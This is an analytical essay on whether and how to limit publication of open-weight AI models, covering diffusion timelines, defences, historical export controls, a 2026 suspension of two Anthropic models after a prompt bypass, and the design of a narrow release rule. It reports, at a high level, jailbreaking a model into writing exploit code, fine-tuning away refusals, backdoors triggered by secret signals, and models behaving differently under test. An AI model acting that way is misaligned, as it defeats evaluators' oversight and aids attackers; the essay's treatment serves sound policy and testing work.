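An attacker also needs hardware. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of NVIDIA's largest chips, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists 64 or more. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which could monitor them, although some hosts promise to keep no records. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, a much larger gap than the four-month lag would lead one to expect. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A well-funded group might therefore have a new capability after four to seven months, and someone running it alone at home after about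 a year.

### Toner's argument

Helen Toner made the best-known case against trying to stop this spread in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepted most of what advocates of nonproliferation believe, including that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thought strict, lasting limits on access would fail and would also damage freedom.

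She distinguishes between policies with frontier targets and policies with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do. For instance, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while any fixed level of skill gets cheaper. Terrorists need only enough skill for their attack, so better models elsewhere don't stop them.

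Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI chips to enriched uranium. Toner asks what would happen if bomb-makers needed less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner argues that AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology hasn't. She observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

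Governments have lost control of a technology this way before. They could restrict strong encryption fairly well while it required expensive machines, but restricting it became much harder in the 1990s, when home computers could run it.

Toner also criticises opponents of limits who show that limits won't work but propose nothing else, because the danger remains. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, they might teach water and power companies what to expect, build the best models' capabilities into ordinary security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against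 many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

Short, targeted limits on release can lengthen a buffer by making it end later. Toner supports them, and she values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasts can also lengthen a buffer by making it start earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

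She doesn't promise that this will be enough, because a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive together. She also excludes the risk that AI escapes human control. She argues that people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore doesn't support publishing a model that could drive rapid self-improvement.

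Toner shows convincingly that a limit on a fixed capability can't last forever. But a limit certain to fail in a year can still be worth having for that year. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, they often say they want a delay of only a year or two, which she thinks is not so different from her own view. They still disagree about how much a delay of that length achieves.

### A timeline for the defences

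Suppose an open model matches a capability 4 to 7 months after a closed model first shows it, as in AISI's tests.

For software, the first step, writing a fix, can be finished while a restriction holds. People who find a serious flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish the flaw, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A flaw that defenders report in month 0 should therefore have a fix by month 3. Installing the fix can take much longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a fix to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require them to take systems offline. Many of the NHS trusts that WannaCry hit had not installed the fix two months after its release.

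AISI dates Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability to April 2026, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on Chrome exploits in August. For that one skill, the buffer lasted only about four months. More than a month into it, open-source projects had patched just 6% of the flaws reported to them.

Models have also sped up turning a published fix into an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, and the model built eight complete exploits from them, the slowest in 5.7 hours. Outside the laboratory, someone exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, according to Digital Today. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users received the update. A longer buffer lets defenders fix more old flaws before an open model arrives.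 After that, their safety depends on how fast they install each new fix.

DNA screening shows how slow the law can be even when the technology exists. In May 2025, Anthropic first warned about its AI helping novices, and Trump ordered the screening framework rewritten. If open models catch up in biology as quickly as in hacking, one would have matched Anthropic's model by the end of that year, but in 2026 the law still didn't require every DNA supplier to screen. Congress took even longer to legislate on bomb-making instructions, at four years.

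Vaccines are the hardest defence to prepare during the buffer, because developers can't make one for a new virus until they know what the virus is. The eleven months that the first COVID-19 vaccines took therefore count from the outbreak, not from month 0. During the buffer, a government can prepare factories, fund treatments that work against many viruses and buy protective equipment. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei called defence against pandemic viruses a "multi-year operational task in the best case".

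| Defence | Time it takes | Ready before an open equivalent in months 4 to 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a reported software flaw | Up to 3 months, by custom | Usually |
| Installation in hospitals and other slow organisations | More than 2 months after the fix in many cases | Partly |
| US law on DNA screening | Still missing in 2026, after an order in May 2025 | No |
| Vaccine for a new virus | About 11 months from genome to first authorisation, at record speed | No, because work starts only after an outbreak |
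| Broad defence against pandemic viruses | Several years | No |

A restriction that delayed the open model by another six months would move its arrival to between months 10 and 13. Hospitals could complete several more rounds of updates, and a legislature already working on DNA screening might finish. Six months would make little difference to vaccine capacity. Biology therefore needs the longest delay, yet nothing suggests that biological capabilities spread more slowly than others. A short delay helps in biology mainly if governments use it for measures they can finish quickly, such as screening and stockpiles.

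An earlier warning may go unused, because it helps only if somebody has the money and authority to act on it. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

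Unlike a limit on release, resilience works whatever model the attacker uses. A hospital with updated software is safer from attackers who use a stolen or foreign model, and from those who use no AI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos of SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is a good reason to delay dangerous releases, but any delay ends, and hospitals will still need protection when it does.

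### What could slow the spread

Supporters of longer limits can reply that a lag of four to seven months results partly from policy, and that governments could lengthen it.

Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chinese companies do have far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Publications* includes an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

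Yet this enormous disadvantage has produced a lag of only a few months. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through cloud services or use domestic ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* states that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Z.ai's own Tang Jie has suggested that it may be widening. Tighter controls could plausibly delay the first open version of each new capability by some months. They can't do much once that version exists or a small cluster is enough to train an equivalent. Toner calls such controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of groups that can train frontier models.

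Action against distillation could in theory add more time. Suppose it made training three times as expensive for a company that now relies on copying. If general progress makes a given capability 2.5 times cheaper each year, the company would need about 14 months to make up the difference with the same chips. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the company finds no other shortcut and that enforcement works completely.

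Enforcement against distillation would have to be very thorough. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Blocking 95% of those would have left 5 billion, which is still enough. The law is also uncertain. AI companies complain that distillation breaches their terms of service, not their copyright, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The White House has hinted at sanctions. A company can protect itself more reliably by offering its strongest model only to selected customers, but everyone else then loses access.

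Some of the delay may come from the developers of open models. @IT reports that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it. Defenders can't rely on this delay, because a company can go back to publishing weights sooner as soon as openness becomes profitable again.

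An agreement between the United States and China could achieve more than either chip controls or action on distillation, because it could stop the models from being published. RedMonk found that almost all of the largest and most capable open models in 2026 were Chinese, so the two governments together could control most of the supply. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, since a pandemic would hurt China too. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export restrictions in October, which suggests that it already sees some releases as dangerous. Agreement on hacking would probably be harder, because each government wants to hack the other.

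Even a good agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two countries. France's Mistral already publishes open models, and more developers could match today's frontier as training costs fall. If costs kept falling 2.5-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1 million in five years. Washington and Beijing would then need the cooperation of every country with a company that could afford to train one.

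## What wider restrictions gain and cost

If a limit on open models had to bind many countries, a simple, wide rule would be the easiest to check, such as a ban on publishing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever it can do. Such a rule would withhold many harmless models, so its supporters have to show that a narrower rule would miss too much. Governments have already tried wide controls on encryption, on hacking software and, in June 2026, on two closed AI models, and each control affected many people who posed no threat.

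### The case for a wide limit

A developer can't release a general model's ability to translate while withholding its ability to write exploits, so a narrow rule restricts lawful users more than its wording implies. Because good coding models tend to be good at hacking, even a narrow rule may cover most of the best models.

Tests also miss dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had to spend time and money removing gpt-oss's refusals to find out how well the model could answer questions about creating biological threats. Under a rule that depends on tests, developers will publish any model whose dangers the tests missed, and they can't take it back.

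A list of named dangers also goes out of date. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2024 recommendations named two, both biological. A release rule covering only those two would have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, which can write exploits. Legislators could add hacking later, but Congress took four years to pass a law on bomb-making instructions.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), compares five plans for doing this, including a ban on producing new AI chips and Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy. They consider limits on open release essential to most of the plans, because governments may have no way to control a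 dangerous model once it has spread.

In one of these plans, world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, and then monitor or shut down large data centres. Barnett and colleagues hope home computers could stay exempt, but think officials might have to restrict what people run at home if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting would require far more invasive ones. On this view, a wide limit on publication now protects people's freedom later.

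An example with invented numbers shows when a wider restriction is worthwhile. Suppose developers publish 20 capable models a year, and one of them is as dangerous as the model in the earlier example, so that delaying it by six months saves 1,000 lives, valued at $5 billion. Tests identify the dangerous model 80% of the time. A narrow rule that delays only the model identified by the tests then saves an average of $4 billion, while a rule that delays all 20 saves $5 billion. The wider rule saves $1 billion more but also delays 19 harmless models. If each of those delays costs lawful users more than about $50 million, the narrow rule is better.

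But if the missed model could do a thousand times as much harm, the wide rule would be worth having unless users lost more than about $50 billion per model. People who fear extinction and people who fear an occasional terrorist attack can therefore agree about the value of open models but disagree about how wide a limit should be.

A wide rule can have gaps too. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that models small enough to run on ordinary computers may fall below that line, and that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power. The EU's threshold triggers safety duties rather than a ban on publication, but a ban with the same threshold would miss a small model that had learned a dangerous skill through distillation.

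### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the United States kept most strong encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, and posting the code online for foreigners to download could count as exporting it.

Officials readily approved programs for export with keys of only 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. American companies therefore often sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weak version of Netscape's browser in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

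The government wanted its spies to read foreign messages, and it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their own. The rules probably helped its spies for some years, though outsiders can't tell how much because the results are secret. The rules did less to keep strong encryption from determined people. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

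Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because they gave officials too much discretion to block publication in advance and did not provide for prompt court review.

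The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. From January 2000, people could post public source code if they notified the government, and companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after one review. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 after the government indicated that it wouldn't enforce them against him. The best-known ruling against the controls therefore never became a lasting precedent, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

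A developer who wanted to publish weights couldn't be very confident in Bernstein's argument. The 1999 judges stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and said they weren't protecting all software. Nobody reads a file of billions of numbers that way, but researchers study weights using other programs, so a court might still protect the weights to some extent.

The controls also made Americans less safe. Many websites kept accepting the weak export keys long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including some US government sites, into using those keys.

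Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use this history in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as a warning about restricting AI, since online shopping and banking came to depend on the encryption that officials had tried to contain. The warning applies well to hacking, where a restriction can deprive defenders of tools they need. It applies less to bioweapons, because a model that helps someone enhance a virus doesn't protect its users the way encryption mostly does.

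### Software for breaking in

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list because they wanted to curb sales of European spyware to repressive governments, which had been using it against dissidents.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 export controls defined intrusion software as software that evades or defeats a computer's defences and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

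Security researchers objected that an exploit written to prove that a flaw is real fits the definition. An explanation of how it works could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's program might have to wait for a licence before telling the company, and users would stay exposed in the meantime. International teams within one company could have the same problem.

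The US Commerce Department published a draft of its own version in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a bug-finding contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department dropped its draft, and the United States asked the other members for changes.

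In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also limited the control on operating tools to those that command and control intrusion software, and excluded tools that only install updates the computer's owner has authorised. The United States finally brought its own rule into force in 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

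The control had some effect on spyware. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that had sold spyware to governments with poor human rights records, so the company needed permission for individual sales outside the EU. But a government can still approve sales it likes, and a buyer can go to a non-member country such as Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group. The gain seems modest, and the 2013 wording burdened people who fix software.

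The 2013 wording caused problems because it described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. American researchers avoided most of the harm because the Commerce Department asked for comments before its rule took effect.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had no such warning in June 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted defenders. Both were closed models, so the order against them restricted access rather than the publication of weights.

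Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, with no details of the security concern.

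Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law's power over emerging technologies, a power that one expert believed the department had never used before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules don't control remote access.

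The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a business could therefore have broken the rules without anyone there opening Claude. For example, a foreign employee might have used a sales program that passed requests to Fable in the background. Anthropic responded to the order by shutting both models down worldwide, so American citizens lost access too, even though the order didn't cover them.

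It is hard to find a risk that the shutdown reduced. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker could have downloaded a model that gave the same help. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order within two days.

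The officials may have known more than they disclosed. They may also have worried that one bypass would lead to others that exposed Mythos's full abilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos, but this claim relies on anonymous sources.

The order lasted 18 days. Lutnick lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he kept the right to reimpose it. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

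The government got a better filter and some promises, but a company that had worked with officials to test Fable before its release might have provided both without a worldwide shutdown. Foreign customers also learned from the shutdown that Washington could cut them off. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. A downloaded Chinese model is an obvious alternative for customers worried about being cut off.

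### Limits by national origin

A wide restriction can also target models by country of origin. In July 2026 the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived interest in Washington in restricting Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had considered several measures the year before. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Another would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked these measures, but some of those officials had since left.

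Within days, senior officials took a more selective position. They supported open weights in general but accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and threatened sanctions for such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models on security grounds.

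The government has since done less than those reports suggested. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services built on its model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Diplomacy is one reason for the restraint. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

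Amodei objects to banning American companies from using Chinese models because the people he worries about wouldn't obey. He wrote in the July statement published by Anthropic that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would do almost nothing to prevent bioweapons or hacking, since a terrorist could still download Kimi even if Airbnb were barred from using Qwen. Amodei added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His own company would be one of them, so his opposition counts in favour of his sincerity.

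An outright ban on foreign open models would hit companies that use them for defense, such as Hugging Face, which investigated the July break-in with a Chinese open model. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, concluded from this that such a ban made no sense.

A model's origin matters more for other risks. A Chinese developer could hide a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal, and DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China. A government is entitled to consider such risks when it chooses suppliers, so the October order is easier to defend than a general ban. But a company that runs published weights on its own computers, or through an American provider as Airbnb says it does, doesn't send its customers' messages to the developer. A rule about where data goes would address the data risk without restricting the weights.

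American limits could also keep American open models from foreigners. In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning AI model imports from China and exports to China, including open models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such controls would force developers to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access. It adds that thieves and intermediaries would get around the checks, and that criminals inside the United States wouldn't face them. The article recommends assessing each model's dangers and giving only vetted researchers access to models that could help design bioweapons.

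Both kinds of limit also harm countries that can't train their own models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For many of the others, a published model is the only advanced AI they can run without sending data abroad. He expects people who lose access to turn to unofficial channels and unsupervised providers. His evidence is indirect and comes mostly from chip smuggling and from office workers using chatbots their employers had banned. It makes the prediction plausible for businesses and hobbyists, but it can't show that would-be terrorists would find an equally good model.

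### Where supporters of limits would stop

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their Knight First Amendment Institute essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. They identify three features of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but haven't seen, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

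| Control | Acts on expected harm | Burdens people who aren't responsible | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export rules | Mostly | Yes: researchers, software companies and their customers | Partly: Congress had authorised export controls, but courts had little power to review a refusal |
| Intrusion software control, as worded in 2013 | Less so: governments had already used spyware on dissidents | Yes: security researchers | Not in the US, where officials published a draft and gave it up |
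| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes: every customer | Largely: a letter took effect the same day |
| Ban on American companies' use of Chinese models | Yes for misuse and backdoors, less so for alleged theft | Yes: the companies and their customers | Depends on whether Congress passes it |

A limit on publishing weights would have the first two marks however carefully legislators wrote it, because it must act before any harm occurs and it binds developers and users who have done nothing wrong. The third is avoidable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified and note that Americans have agreed to new government powers before, as they did after terrorists began to use dynamite. They also regard export controls on chips as fairly modest.

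Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that restrictions will escalate. If a government limits open models and the capability spreads anyway within months, keeping the limit effective would require officials to restrict access to closed models too, then license each release, and perhaps control where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. If supporters can't answer, the two argue, we should expect their demands to grow with each new model.

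This demand is fair, and the fear behind it isn't far-fetched. Barnett and colleagues list measures for a possible halt that include tracking the location of key researchers, banning some lines of research on algorithms and limiting sales of gaming chips. They don't recommend all of these at once, and some plans need few of them. But someone who thinks extinction is at stake will find it hard to promise never to go further.

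Each side believes that the other's policy leads to a more intrusive state. Barnett and colleagues expect open release to end with officials inspecting home computers, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect much the same result from trying to prevent open release. Toner's point about falling costs supports Kapoor and Narayanan. If any fixed capability eventually becomes cheap enough to train on ordinary equipment, limits on publication can only postpone the choice between inspecting people's computers and living with the danger. Barnett and colleagues would answer that this is why they also want to slow research on algorithms. A permanent limit would therefore have to cover research as well as publication.

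Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, but they admit that the legislatures and agencies this depends on have so far done little. Their argument is strongest against wide and permanent limits. It is weaker against a short delay for one dangerous model, because supporters of such a delay can say exactly where they would stop restricting releases.

### The industry letter and the money behind it

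Officials' interest in restricting Chinese models prompted the letter that NVIDIA published on 24 July 2026. It began with 25 signatories and had 77 within days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Besides their claims about cyber-defence, the signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. An organisation can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one.

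The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies as well as among developers. A customer who holds the weights can't get locked into one supplier. They add that if a few closed models do most of the world's work, a fault or break-in at one company could affect everyone. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas.

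Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Falling prices and the big closed-model companies' loss of market share in early 2026 suggest that the competition is real. The Fable shutdown supports the concern about depending on a few suppliers, since one letter from the government disabled a leading model everywhere.

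But these benefits come from open models as a whole, and most open models aren't dangerous. If a rule withheld one model that could write reliable exploits, a school could still download hundreds of others. The letter is therefore a much stronger argument against a wide limit than against a narrow one. Its signatories mostly argue against prohibiting open weights altogether, which Amodei doesn't propose. Some of the benefits are also possible without openness. Just Security points out that outside audits can make closed models more transparent, and that independent oversight of release decisions can keep a few executives from holding all the power.

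Almost all of the strongest open models are now Chinese, which changes the worry about driving innovation overseas. An American limit on publication would restrict the few American companies that might offer an alternative. If the government also banned the Chinese models, American businesses would have no strong open models left, while everyone else could keep using the Chinese ones.

Most of the signatories would gain from what they recommend. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the others would like to reduce OpenAI and Anthropic's dominance of the market, as The Decoder notes. Meta, Mistral and Reflection have published their own open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, which benefit from cheap AI.

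Companies that sell closed models have at least as much at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in May, as the company prepared to go public. Cheap open models threaten the prices it can charge. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, these laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models.

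The New York Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had signed the letter, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. The public can't check the report or his denial, but both could be accurate, because someone can lobby against particular Chinese companies without asking for a ban on all open models.

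Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake, so it helps to look for claims that go against the speaker's interests. Amodei argues against banning Chinese models, even though a ban would help Anthropic sell Claude. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights. Google and OpenAI also seem to have acted against their interests by signing, since both earn far more from closed models. But they signed only after dozens of others had, and Google has popular open models too. Where each side's claims match its financial interests, as on whether openness makes AI safer, tests and incidents are better evidence than anyone's letter.

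## How a narrow release rule is written

A narrow release rule names a dangerous capability and restricts only the models that have it. An invented rule about cyberattacks might read like this:

> Before a developer publishes a model's weights, an independent agency has 30 days to test the model. Testers first try to remove its safeguards. If the model then builds working exploits in at least 10% of attempts on a set of recently fixed software flaws, the developer must wait six months before publishing the weights, but may sell access through its own servers in the meantime. The developer can appeal to a court. The rule lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it.

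Each part of this rule could make it so broad that it holds back harmless models, or so weak that it lets dangerous ones through.

### The capability and the threshold

A rule against releasing models that can build working exploits is better than one about "cyber capability" in general, because attackers need working exploits and testers can count how often a model produces them. The general rule would be far too broad, since it would cover any model that explains security flaws to programmers. A rule about models that can bring down a country's power grid would cover almost no models. No tester could safely check for that ability, and a model could help with thousands of ransomware attacks without having it.

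The score at which a rule takes effect matters as much as the capability it restricts. On Anthropic's Chrome test, GLM-5.3 succeeded about 12% of the time and Mythos Preview about 14%. A 10% threshold would have covered both models, and a 15% threshold would have covered neither. Nobody has shown that real attacks become much more common at a particular score, so whoever picks the number is partly guessing.

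Luck also affects the score. A model with a true success rate of 12% will score below 10% about one time in ten if testers make 410 independent attempts, the number in Anthropic's test, and more than a quarter of the time if they make only 50. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the percentage. Otherwise, a developer could repeat short tests until one produced a low enough score.

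Legislators can allow for such errors with a safety margin. If they consider a 20% success rate unacceptable, they can set the threshold at 10%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and account bans reduce the danger. Concordia AI and Z.AI concede that this assumes the company runs those controls well.

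### Testing what a downloader could get

A company that sells access to a model can test it as customers will use it, with the filters running. That test is of little use for an open release, because the filters stay on the company's server. If a model scores 2% on the exploit test with its filters on and 12% with them off, anyone who downloads it gets the model that scores 12%.

Besides turning off the filters, testers need to use adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. Without it, the model itself may still refuse requests, as gpt-oss did until OpenAI trained its refusals away. Sending requests and reading the answers shows only the least that an attacker could get from the model, so testers need to alter the weights to get a better idea of the most.

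Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research in which a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself could be made to write, undid a model's safety training. Other researchers found that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough to defeat methods meant to make it forget dangerous knowledge. The gap between a model's behavior with and without safeguards also widens as models get larger, so a developer can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

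The rule also has to specify how hard testers should try. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe four kinds of user: ordinary people who use jailbreaks they find online, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. If testers imitate only ordinary people, the rule will prevent little, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone. But a group with unlimited data and computing power could teach nearly any capable model to write exploits, so nearly all such models would fail if testers imitated that group.

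A sensible rule would give testers a fixed amount of computing power and training data to test the new model. They would use the same amount on the best open model already available, because otherwise they couldn't tell how much the new release adds.

Even a modest budget might be too much for a university that wants to publish a small translation model. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. The invented rule needs a similar exemption, or it will make harmless releases too expensive. The exemption shouldn't depend on size alone, because a small model can learn a narrow skill through distillation.

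A careful test can still miss something, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. A developer might also change a model after it has passed. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, the tools it can use or how they release it.

### Who decides

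The developer knows the model best and can test it earliest, but is biased toward release because withholding the model may lose it money and customers. A government agency may instead refuse too often, because people blame officials when a model they approved causes a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost when officials delay a harmless one. Officials can also act on evidence that nobody else can check, as they did in the order against Fable 5. Outside evaluators could run the tests and publish the results, leaving the agency to apply the threshold.

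An agency with no deadline can block a release by never making a decision. The invented rule sets a 30-day deadline but doesn't cover what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer may then publish, a legislature could make the rule ineffective by not funding enough testers. If the developer must keep waiting, the same shortage could hold back every model.

### What happens to a model that fails

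The hypothetical rule imposes a six-month delay, which is fairly easy to enforce and ends automatically. Six months suits exploits better than help with making a new biological virus, because defences against a virus take longer to build.

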